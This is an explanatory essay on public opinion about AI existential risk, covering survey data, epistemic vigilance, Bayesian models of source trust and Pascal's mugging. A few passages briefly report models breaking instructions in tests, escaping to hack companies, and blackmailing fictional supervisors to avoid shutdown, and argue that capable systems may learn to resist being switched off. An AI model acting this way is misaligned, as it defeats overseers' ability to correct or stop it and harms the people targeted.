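# Why people resist unfamiliar high-stakes claims such as AI existential risk, and what persuades them

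## What is being claimed and how many people already accept it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Researchers and writers debated it in small circles for decades, and it became a subject of wider public debate after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some scientists, company heads and campaigners now try to convince the public of the danger, while others try to convince the public otherwise. Psychologists, pollsters and campaigners have studied how people respond to the warnings, and in particular why many discount them. Part of the explanation applies to any unfamiliar claim with enormous stakes. People have little to check such a claim against, and they have both good and bad reasons to be wary of it.

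People who warn of AI existential risk argue, roughly, that several companies are trying to build AI systems that surpass people at almost every kind of intellectual work, without knowing how to control what those systems aim for. Engineers train such a system on vast amounts of data instead of writing it line by line, and they argue that nobody can yet reliably tell what aims a trained system has, or set them in advance. A system much more capable than its makers might then get its way if its aims clash with theirs. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building such systems, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is aiming for AI "far smarter than all humans" and does not know how to do that safely. Proponents also point to past incidents. TVW mentions reports that leading models broke their instructions during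 tests and in some cases got out and hacked real companies, and that in simulations models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He regards "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because people will get their information through AI. Other critics object that talk of doomsday distracts from more immediate harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over small competitors. These last two objections are about the effects of spreading the claim, so they could hold even if the claim were true.

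Specialists also disagree, so their opinions don't settle the question for the listener. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knows enough to give a number.

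### What it means to be convinced

A person can come to believe that existential risk from AI is real, or raise her estimate of its probability, which people in the field call her p(doom). She can also move it up her list of problems that deserve attention, or become willing to act on it, such as by writing to a legislator or giving money. The survey evidence suggests that one of these changes does not reliably lead to the next.

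The most widely used test sentence is a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, signed by many AI researchers and company heads. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they put this risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement (where worry about AI is common), put the statement to Americans that year, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

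*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up study of people's objections. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new US respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and sorted the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed. An answer could fall into more than one category. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more, often climate change. Another 23.4% simply said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it is not a threat yet. Some 8.8% wrote that people would keep AI under control, and the same share mentioned its benefits. Only 2.9% brought up science fiction, and two people objected that an AI has no body.

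So the biggest complaint was about priority. A respondent who writes that climate change is more urgent may already grant that AI could kill everyone, in which case further proof of the danger is wasted on her, and what she would need is a reason to act on it now. The "not yet" answers are odder. One respondent could not get Siri to take dictation and concluded that the danger was far off. As Rethink Priorities observed, many people treated the harmlessness of current systems as settling the question, without any further premise about how fast AI improves or how long preparation takes. (They were writing in 2023, and today's systems might draw that reply from fewer people.)

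There are several reasons to treat these percentages with caution. The CAIS wording encourages respondents to compare threats, and many did; one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." A statement without the comparison might have produced a different list. The sample was not weighted to match the US population. And, as the researchers warn, people's explanations of their opinions may be rationalisations after the fact, so someone may still disagree once their stated objection is resolved.

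People can give extinction from AI a substantial probability without treating it as a priority. In the comments on the study, its author David Moss reported that an earlier Rethink Priorities survey had asked respondents how likely AI was to cause extinction. The median answer was 15%, though 13% of respondents said exactly zero and about 30% answered from 0 to 4%. Scher summarises a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts as a median of "something like a 10% chance". The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it does not suggest that the typical American thinks the risk is much smaller than the typical AI researcher does. Anyone who took a 15% chance of extinction literally would presumably rank it above nearly every other public problem. Since few people do, many of them probably use "15%" to mean something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

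A survey by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, shows most clearly how low the issue ranked. In June 2025 the foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), using samples meant to represent each population. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two people who work for Seismic, reports that respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. Yet around 60% of people in this and other polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The paper adds that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass mobilisation and that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low.

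Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) blames the extinction message for this. That reading is possible, and it suits the report's case for talking about jobs and children, but the same facts would appear if people accepted the message and saw nothing useful that they personally could do. The press release for the survey carried the headline that the public was "ready to mobilize", a claim that rests on the five groups Seismic judged closest to civic action. The survey also records only what people say, and saying that one might act takes little effort.

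The low ranking may also be out of date. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. People are more likely to name a new technology when asked about the next five years than when asked about important problems in general, so the two surveys alone cannot show how much opinion has changed.

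### Opinion in autumn 2026

Several polls appeared in the United States in September 2026, during heavy news coverage of AI dangers. Public First polled for Politico just after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results of that poll, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, from the other end of politics, gives the same total. The other American figures below come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports the most recent poll, which the firm Russian Field and the popular-science site Naked Science conducted in Russia.

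| When | Who answered | Matter of the question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |
| Published 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll |
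| September | US liberals and conservatives | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | YouGov |
| 3–6 November | 1,800 Russian adults | Fears that AI will slip out of human control | 18% definitely justified, 41% rather justified, 31% exaggerated | Komsomolskaya Pravda |

The two general American polls found nearly the same share of adults who take the danger very seriously. In Politico's, 37% see a significant risk or near certainty, and in Quinnipiac's, 38% are very concerned. The results differ more for the milder answers, with 26% seeing a moderate risk in Politico's poll and 35% somewhat concerned in Quinnipiac's, for totals of 63% and 73%.

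The 73% figure for Americans also counts respondents who picture a terrorist with a chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many accept the argument about systems with aims of their own. Asked to choose in a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. In Russia, 68% of respondents over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 29.

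### How wording and format change the answer

Politico's poll found that 48% favored pausing AI development and 31% favored continuing it. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Opinion may not have changed between the polls, because Politico's only choices were pausing and continuing, and many people who want to slow down evidently pick the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

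Small changes in wording matter too. In March 2026, YouGov asked about concern that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 84% for misinformation. In September, Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* human survival, which is much easier to accept. Some of the gap between YouGov's 41% and Quinnipiac's 73% may reflect the six months of news in between, and some the difference between "a technology" and AI, so the two polls don't isolate the effect of the verb.

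Worry also differs from belief. Monmouth University asked how *worried* people were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% were very or somewhat worried. Moss pointed out that this question mixes an emotion with a forecast. An anxious person who thinks the chance is 1% may say "very worried", and a fatalist who thinks it is 50% may not. Pew's long-running question, used in Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), is even less direct a measure of belief in extinction risk, because it measures whether more AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited and doesn't mention extinction.

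Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which may partly explain the 59% agreement with the CAIS statement. Agree-or-disagree questions also hide how many people are undecided. In a UK survey of 2,000 people by King's College London (2026), only 24% agreed that AI is positive for humanity, but another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

Even the political divide depends on the question asked. In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents on the right and 17% on the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI risks in general "very serious".

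The safest comparison is between answers to the same question at different times. Our World in Data notes that such series are rare for AI. In one of them, from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

### Kinds of argument

An *object-level argument* is about the matter itself. One example is the argument that switching off an AI system would stop it from achieving almost any goal, so a capable system may learn to resist being switched off. A *meta-level argument* is about who believes the claim or how to judge claims of this sort. Scher makes one when he cites the median answer of surveyed AI researchers, which can impress a listener who doesn't understand how AI might kill anyone.

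A speaker makes a *weaker claim* when they assert less than they believe. For example, someone who privately expects AI to cause human extinction might say only that it could cause serious accidents. The weaker claim is easier to accept, but a listener who accepts it may not accept the stronger one, and may think ordinary safety rules are enough.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The simplest method is to ask people a question, show them a message and ask again, but opinions also change for other reasons. According to YouGov, concern about the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. A charity that spent those years warning liberals about AI, and surveyed them only at the beginning and the end, would have seen that rise even if nobody had noticed its warnings. If it had warned conservatives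 instead, it would have concluded that it had failed.

The remedy is a *control group*. Researchers divide people at random into those who see the message and those who see nothing, or a text on some unrelated subject, and subtract the change in the second group from the change in the first. To take invented numbers, if readers of an essay raise their average p(doom) from 15% to 22%, while the control group goes from 15% to 19% because of an incident in that week's news, the effect of the essay is

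(22 − 15) − (19 − 15) = 3 percentage points,

and not 7. Some researchers skip the first round of questions and compare the two groups only afterwards. This needs more participants, but it avoids a subtler trouble, which is that people who have just written down "15%" may stick near it in order to look consistent.

*Demand effects*, changes in answers that come from guessing what the researcher wants, can distort results even when a study has a control group. People who have just read several pages on the dangers of AI can easily guess the hoped-for answer when asked how dangerous AI is. The control group has had no such hint, so if readers give that answer out of politeness, it looks like persuasion in the results. To reduce this problem, researchers can disguise the purpose of the study, put the questions in a seemingly separate survey, or ask whether participants will give something up,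 such as part of their payment.

*Follow-up* means asking the same people again days or months later. Without it, a researcher cannot tell a lasting change of mind from a passing impression. But people who found the message tiresome may be the ones who drop out, which would make the remaining sample look more convinced than the original one was.

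## Why a strange claim lowers trust in the person making it

A newcomer to the arguments about AI risk cannot look inside an AI system to check whether a warning is true, but she can compare the warning with what she already believes and ask what sort of person would say it. Psychologists call these checks on claims and speakers *epistemic vigilance*. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people could not benefit from talking to each other without such checks, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly and speakers sometimes gain by misleading. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust strangers not to collide with them but also watch where the strangers are going, mostly without noticing.

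On this account, a trustworthy speaker is competent enough to have real information and benevolent enough to want to share it. A listener may doubt either quality in someone who warns about AI. A worried student may be sincere but know little about machine learning. The head of an AI company knows the technology but may profit from making it sound powerful.

Some psychologists hold that people believe what they hear by default and doubt it only afterwards. Daniel Gilbert's team gave participants made-up definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. But it makes no difference to anyone whether a sentence about a Hopi word is false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with sentences that would matter if false, such as "Patrick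 is a good father", participants no longer believed them automatically. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people put effort into checking only information that could affect them. If so, a claim that everyone might die is likely to get a thorough check.

When a claim contradicts a listener's beliefs, her response depends on whether she is more confident in those beliefs or in the speaker. She ignores a drunk who reports a white elephant around the corner. If Gil looks about 22 and tells her he is 29, she corrects her guess, because he ought to know. The choice is harder when she is confident in both her belief and the speaker. Suppose she thinks Gil is a doctor, and her trusted friend Lucy says he is only 22. Almost nobody qualifies that young, so she must either trust Lucy less or become less sure that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect her to make the smallest change that restores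 coherence. For a newcomer who thinks of AI as a clever autocomplete, the smallest change is to decide that a speaker who warns of existential risk is a bit odd. Accepting the warning would require her to rethink her children's future and her government's competence.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday* and now calls it *open vigilance*, because the checks let people accept more than they otherwise could. He says in the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* that people judge broadly plausible news mainly by its source but are sceptical of news that is too implausible.

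### The arithmetic of trust

Philosophers have worked out how these checks would go in a listener who follows the rules of probability. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave the simplest version in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out its assumptions. The speaker is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. A reliable speaker asserts the claim if it is true and never if it is false. An unreliable speaker's words have no connection with the truth, so she is as likely to assert the claim when it is false as when it is true. The listener starts with three numbers:

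- *p*, the probability she gives the claim before anyone asserts it
- *r*, the probability that the speaker is reliable
- *a*, the probability that an unreliable speaker would assert this claim

She can come to hear the claim in two ways. The speaker may be reliable and the claim true, which has probability *pr*. Or the speaker may be unreliable and say it anyway, which has probability *a*(1 − *r*). Once she has heard it, the probability that the speaker is reliable is the share of the total that comes from reliable speakers:

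new *r* = *pr* / (*pr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

The claim may also be true when the speaker is unreliable and right by luck, which adds *pa*(1 − *r*) to the cases in which it is true. So

new *p* = *p*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*pr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

Suppose a listener trusts a speaker at *r* = 0.8, and *a* is 0.1. A claim that seemed as likely as not (*p* = 0.5) raises trust to 0.4/0.42, or 0.95. A claim that seemed to have a 1% chance (*p* = 0.01) lowers trust to 0.008/0.028, or 0.29, and belief in the claim also reaches only 0.29.

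Whether trust rises or falls is easiest to see in odds, the probability that the speaker is reliable divided by the probability that she is not. Dividing the new *r* by its complement gives

new odds = old odds × *p*/*a*

so trust falls exactly when *p* is smaller than *a*. The listener's initial opinion of the speaker affects how far trust moves, but not in which direction (unless she was certain about the speaker, in which case it doesn't move at all).

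| Starting *p* | *a* | Trust afterwards (from 0.80) | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row shows why people readily accept many improbable statements. If a neighbour reads out last night's winning lottery number, that number had only a tiny chance of being drawn. But an unreliable neighbour would have no special reason to name it, so *a* is just as tiny and trust in the neighbour doesn't change. A claim lowers trust in the speaker when it is improbable and is also the sort of thing that unreliable people say.

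In this model, the listener's belief in the claim always rises, even when her trust in the speaker falls sharply. The listener in the third row ends up thinking that the speaker is probably unreliable, and also that the claim is about 29 times as likely as she had thought. She also believes the speaker's later claims less. If the speaker then makes an unrelated claim with *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, her belief in it reaches 0.83, when it would have reached 0.98 without the strange claim.

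The 1% is only an illustration. A listener whose real estimate was 15%, the median answer in the Rethink Priorities survey, would trust the speaker more after hearing the warning, unless *a* were above 15%. The warning should reduce trust mainly among listeners whose estimates start near zero.

A jump from 1% to 29% on one person's word also seems far too large for a forecast. It comes from assuming that reliable speakers are never wrong, but nobody knows enough about what AI will do to justify that assumption. Suppose instead that a reliable speaker would raise the alarm with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. With *p* = 0.01, the chance that a reliable speaker raises it is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.06, which replaces *p* in the comparison with *a*. Trust then falls only from 0.80 to 0.70, and belief in the claim rises to 0.11. So if listeners allow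 for honest error, a strange warning reduces their trust in the speaker less, but also persuades them less.

Erik Olsson's model differs in allowing for speakers who are wrong more often than a coin toss would be. Merdes and colleagues call this *anti-reliability*, and the listener should treat such a speaker's word as evidence for the opposite. The model represents the listener's trust as a spread of possible reliabilities, from always wrong to always right, rather than as a single number. In Merdes and colleagues' simulations, the average of this spread starts at two thirds. One assertion of a claim with a 1% prior lowers the average to about 0.5 and raises the claim's probability only to about 2%. A second, unrelated claim that is just as strange lowers the average to about 0.4. Once the average is below 0.5, anything the speaker asserts becomes less believable because she asserted it,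 even though nobody has caught her in an error.

### Experiments with unexpected claims

The models describe an ideal reasoner. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether ordinary people reason in a similar way. They recruited 131 people, largely through mailing lists at Lund University, and asked them to rate the reliability of six speakers from 0 to 10. One speaker, Michael, was described to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict. Participants then read his recommendation for a severe cough, which was plenty to drink for some and valium for others, and rated him again. Across the six topics, expected claims raised the rating by 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12.

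They repeated the experiment with 79 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Expected claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2. The 95% interval for that change ran from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, which is too wide to tell whether unexpected claims had an effect. The claims may have seemed less strange to the second group. In companion experiments, people rated how convincing the unexpected claims were before hearing who made them. People from the Lund lists gave them 2.96 out of 10, and Mechanical Turk workers gave them 4.31.

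A further experiment, with 416 participants, gives better evidence that people lose trust in a speaker this way without being prompted, because the researchers never mentioned reliability. Participants read that Michael had told someone about a cough remedy and later said that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the later claim, which scored 0.64 points lower when the first claim was strange than when it was ordinary. Compared with no first claim, a strange one lowered the rating by 0.56 points and an ordinary one raised it by 0.09, so most of the difference seems to come from losing trust rather than gaining it. However, neither comparison with no first claim was conclusive by the strict standard that Collins and colleagues had set.

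They also found signs of anti-reliability. When an untrustworthy speaker made a claim, participants found it less convincing than before, by 0.72 points in the Lund sample and 1.73 on Mechanical Turk. The cough example is somewhat weak evidence of this, since a drug addict has a motive to recommend valium whether or not it works, which means *a* is very high in the model. But the average covers several topics, and the result fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's.

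In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) used a claim closer to a warning. They asked 100 people how likely the UK stock market was to crash within six months, and the average answer was 29%. An economist then said he was completely certain that it would. Participants now thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. (Trust recovered as other economists agreed with him; see the section on how other people's reactions shape belief.) Participants had also thought it 77% likely that Norway's salmon would multiply, and their trust in a biologist who predicted this hardly changed.

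Madsen and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not measure *a*, so the study cannot show that trust falls exactly when *p* is below *a*. If the model is right, their participants must have thought that an unreliable economist would predict a crash more than 29% of the time, which is plausible. No participant in these experiments heard a claim nearly as strange as human extinction or had a stake in the answer. The experiments support the direction of the effect but do not show how large it would be for AI warnings.

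### Weird beliefs and gullibility

A listener may also judge a speaker by the kind of person who tends to believe strange things. Some evidence supports this inference. Ted Goertzel's *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (1994) surveyed 348 New Jersey residents and found that people who believed one conspiracy theory were more likely to believe others. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook et al., 2015) asked participants to rate the profundity of sentences that a computer had assembled from impressive words. People who rated them as more profound tended to do worse on tests of reasoning and were more inclined to believe in conspiracies and the paranormal. So a listener who learns that a speaker also believes in astrology has some reason to lower *r*.

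It is a weaker reason when the only strange thing she knows about the speaker is the claim at issue. Neither study asked about AI. The researchers also chose beliefs they considered mostly unfounded, so their correlations may not hold for beliefs that are merely unusual. Someone may come to an unusual belief because they accept whatever they hear, or because they have spent years on a subject few people study. These two kinds of people can be hard to tell apart in a short conversation.

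Mercier doubts that gullibility explains even the standard examples of it, such as flat-earthers, who reject what nearly every authority tells them. He thinks many of them are drawn by the company of fellow believers, or by the chance to do their own research when they otherwise have little influence over what others think. He also distinguishes *intuitive* beliefs, which people act on as readily as they would on seeing a desk in front of them, from *reflective* beliefs, which they may profess with little effect on their behaviour. So a newcomer has another way to discount a warning without thinking the speaker a fool. If someone says that AI may kill everyone within ten years but keeps saving for a pension, the newcomer may conclude that the belief is reflective and that she needn't act on it either.

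A speaker's group can lower trust further. In Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, Pascal Boyer describes a community of believers that did not welcome dissenters and made it hard for even a neutral journalist to get interviews. He suggests that people in such circumstances drop their usual vigilance. A listener who thinks a claim comes from such a group should raise *a*, because members would repeat the claim whether or not it was true.

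### Doomsday prophecy and science fiction

Some critics compare worry about AI to religion. They say believers expect an all-knowing, all-powerful being to destroy humanity because people specified its goals imperfectly, and that some believers even offer a date. The comparison can be an insult, but it can also be an argument that affects two of the numbers in the model.

Comparing AI risk to doomsday prophecies lowers *p* by grouping the claim with predictions that have failed. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and every other dated prophecy of the end of the world has also failed. A listener who knows nothing else about AI risk could reasonably start from that record. The comparison also raises *a*, since people in many times and places have announced the end of the world without good evidence, and an unreliable speaker might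 well do so again. In the table, when *p* is 1%, raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the belief a listener should have in the claim after hearing the speaker, from 0.29 to 0.08.

Critics add that some people who warn about AI earn their living or have built their reputation by doing so. This also raises *a*, because they have a reason to give the warning whether or not it is true. By the same reasoning, *a* should be lower for an engineer who calls her own well-paid work dangerous than for a fundraiser who calls that work dangerous.

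Science fiction makes the claim less credible mostly through *a*. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* (1984) can describe machines turning on their makers without knowing anything about machines, so a listener learns little from hearing someone describe it. People may also assume that an entertaining story is unlikely to be true, which would lower *p*. However, newcomers may seldom reason this way. Hardly any of the Americans who told Rethink Priorities why they disagreed with the CAIS statement mentioned science fiction. They were judging a written sentence, and people may think of science fiction more readily when a stranger makes the claim in person. Still, based on the survey, advocates have little reason to spend much of their time explaining that they don't mean the Terminator.

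### When the inference misfires

Rejecting claims that sound mad is a sensible rule that is usually right, but it also leads people to reject the few that are true. It misled sceptics of early vaccination, which is Mercier's example. He asks his listeners to imagine that they know nothing about vaccines and meet a tribe that takes blood from a sick cow and puts it into a healthy baby. They would think the tribe was nuts. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, adds that at most points in history a patient would have been justified in refusing a doctor who proposed to give her something from a sick person.

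Suppose that one doomsday claim in a hundred is true. A listener who gives each claim a 1% chance is right about the class as a whole, but she makes a mistake if she then declines to look at evidence that might distinguish one claim from another. A prophecy based on a vision gives her nothing to examine, but she can examine some premises of the argument about AI, such as whether engineers can tell what aims a trained system has. Critics reply that the most important premises concern machines that don't exist yet, so nobody can test those either. This is a fair objection to a high estimate, but it doesn't show that the AI claim deserves the same estimate as a prophecy.

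People can dispute which class a claim belongs to. A listener could group AI risk with scientists' warnings about their own inventions, and that record, which includes nuclear weapons, is much less comforting. A record of predicted human extinctions can contain only failed predictions, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. This does not explain every failed prophecy, since many prophets foretold floods or divine judgements that some people would survive, and those did not come either.

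Simulations by Merdes and colleagues suggest that judging speakers by one's own expectations brings little benefit even in general. Each simulated listener received ten reports from one source about whether a hypothesis was true. Some listeners adjusted their trust in the source according to how well each report fitted their current belief, using either Bovens and Hartmann's model or Olsson's. Others kept their trust fixed at about two thirds. When listeners began with no idea whether the hypothesis was true, those who adjusted their trust ended up hardly more accurate than those who did not.

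The researchers then told the listeners how often hypotheses of that kind were true. When nearly all or nearly none were true, the listeners who adjusted their trust relied so heavily on this knowledge that they virtually ignored the reports. With a highly reliable source, those using Olsson's model did worse than those with fixed trust. A truthful speaker whose claim is of a kind that is usually false is in much the same position as that source. The listener correctly believes that most such claims are false, so she dismisses someone who could have told her about an exception.

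The listener would do better to judge the speaker by results. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes *outcome-based* updating, in which the listener checks what a source said against what later happened, from *expectation-based* updating, in which she checks it only against her own beliefs. No one can check a prediction of extinction against the outcome and then act on the answer. But people who warn about AI also make smaller predictions, for instance that models will try to avoid being switched off in tests, and a newcomer can check whether those came true. A good record on such predictions would raise *r*, though a speaker can be right about what happens in a laboratory and still be wrong about whether it ends in human extinction.

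## Why people discount arguments they cannot refute

A newcomer may think a speaker honest and well informed, follow her whole argument for existential risk, find no mistake in it, and still not believe the conclusion. The blogger Scott Alexander defended people who do this in an essay of 2013, which he reposted on his own site in 2019 as *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. *Epistemic learned helplessness* is his name for declining to accept a convincing argument because false claims often come with convincing arguments too. (Psychologists speak of learned helplessness when animals or people stop trying to escape something unpleasant after many failures.)

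Alexander decided that it would be a terrible idea for people to accept whatever someone proves to them, though he had at first agreed with a friend who complained that people lack this basic skill. He reckons he could out-argue an average uneducated person on most topics, whichever side he took. If that person changed her mind every time she lost an argument, she would believe whatever the last clever talker had told her, and some clever talkers are swindlers. She is safer saying that the argument fits together but she just knows it is wrong.

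Alexander is in the same position when he meets specialists. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus had been a comet, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots. Each seemed to have proved his case, but they contradicted one another, since Noah's Flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him were therefore wrong. On ancient history he now accepts what professors of archaeology think, and if someone brings him a good argument against them, he nods but refuses to change his mind.

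### What a convincing argument is worth

Suppose that 90% of true exotic claims come with an argument that a certain listener finds convincing, and that 60% of false ones do too. (These are invented numbers.) Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly her feeling of being convinced supports the claim:

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

To update her belief, she multiplies her odds by this ratio. If she started at 1%, her odds were 1 to 99. They become 1.5 to 99, a probability of about 1.5%, so an argument she could not refute has raised her estimate by about half a percentage point.

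The result depends mostly on how often false claims convince her:

| Share of false claims that convince her | Likelihood ratio | Belief if she started at 1% | Belief if she started at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1% | 15% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 21% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% | 61% |
| 1% | 90 | 48% | 94% |

The first row is Alexander's case. He says that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he should ignore both and stick with his prior (the probability he started with). When he read rival crackpots on ancient history, he was in effect measuring the first column's number for himself, and it was very high.

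With these numbers, an unconvincing argument lowers a listener's belief more than a convincing one raises it. Of true claims, 10% lack a convincing argument, compared with 40% of false ones, so a listener who hears an unconvincing argument should divide her odds by four. Her probability falls from 1% to about 0.25%. An advocate who explains the case badly may therefore leave people less worried than they were before.

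In experiments in 2025 and 2026, AI systems changed people's minds (see the section on conversation), which is a reason to discount eloquence further. If anyone can easily get a persuasive case for anything, more false claims will come with one. If the share of false claims that come with a convincing argument rises from 60% to 85%, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.06.

Alexander overstates his conclusion when he says that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument is right. The arithmetic only justifies leaving his estimate unchanged. Someone who gave extinction from AI a 1% chance before the conversation should still give it 1% afterwards. She should also discount a polished argument that AI is safe, because she is no better at spotting the mistakes in that one.

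### Why enormous stakes arouse suspicion

A speaker may reply that the danger deserves attention even if the argument for it is probably wrong, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an average loss of 80 million. This is reasoning by *expected value*, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Many listeners find this reasoning more suspicious than the original argument, and a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging* shows why they might.

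In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction from AI, describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people. The number has more digits than the known universe has atoms. The stranger can make it vastly larger by adding a symbol or two, which hardly makes his absurd story any more absurd. So however small a probability the victim gives the threat, the stranger can name a number that makes it worth paying.

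Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, so Pascal's expected gain in happy days is

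10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99

Pascal sees "no flaw in your mathematics" and hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky had no solution to Pascal's mugging, but he wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He wondered whether he had an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". He has spent much of his life asking people to follow an argument to a strange conclusion, but he wouldn't act on this argument even though he couldn't refute it. Alexander says he has never met anyone who lives by its implications, and he approves of this.

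One defence is to believe a promise less the larger it is. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of returning ten times the money, and a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objects to this. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The same defence makes sense in ordinary life. Anyone can easily invent enormous stakes, and people who want money or obedience have a reason to, so a listener can reasonably expect such stakes more often in false appeals than in true ones.

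*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Dylan Balfour, presents a version of the mugging that replaces magic with published work on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will pay the electricity bill of a laboratory whose vaccine will save humanity. The descendant thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that this is true. But if humanity survives for another billion years, ten quadrillion people might live, so the pint saves ten lives on average. The stranger adds that any action, even choosing where to buy groceries, has some tiny chance of causing or preventing extinction, and that anyone who consistently followed expected value would have to think about little else. A speaker who multiplies the risk from AI by the number of people who might ever live is making the same calculation as the stranger.

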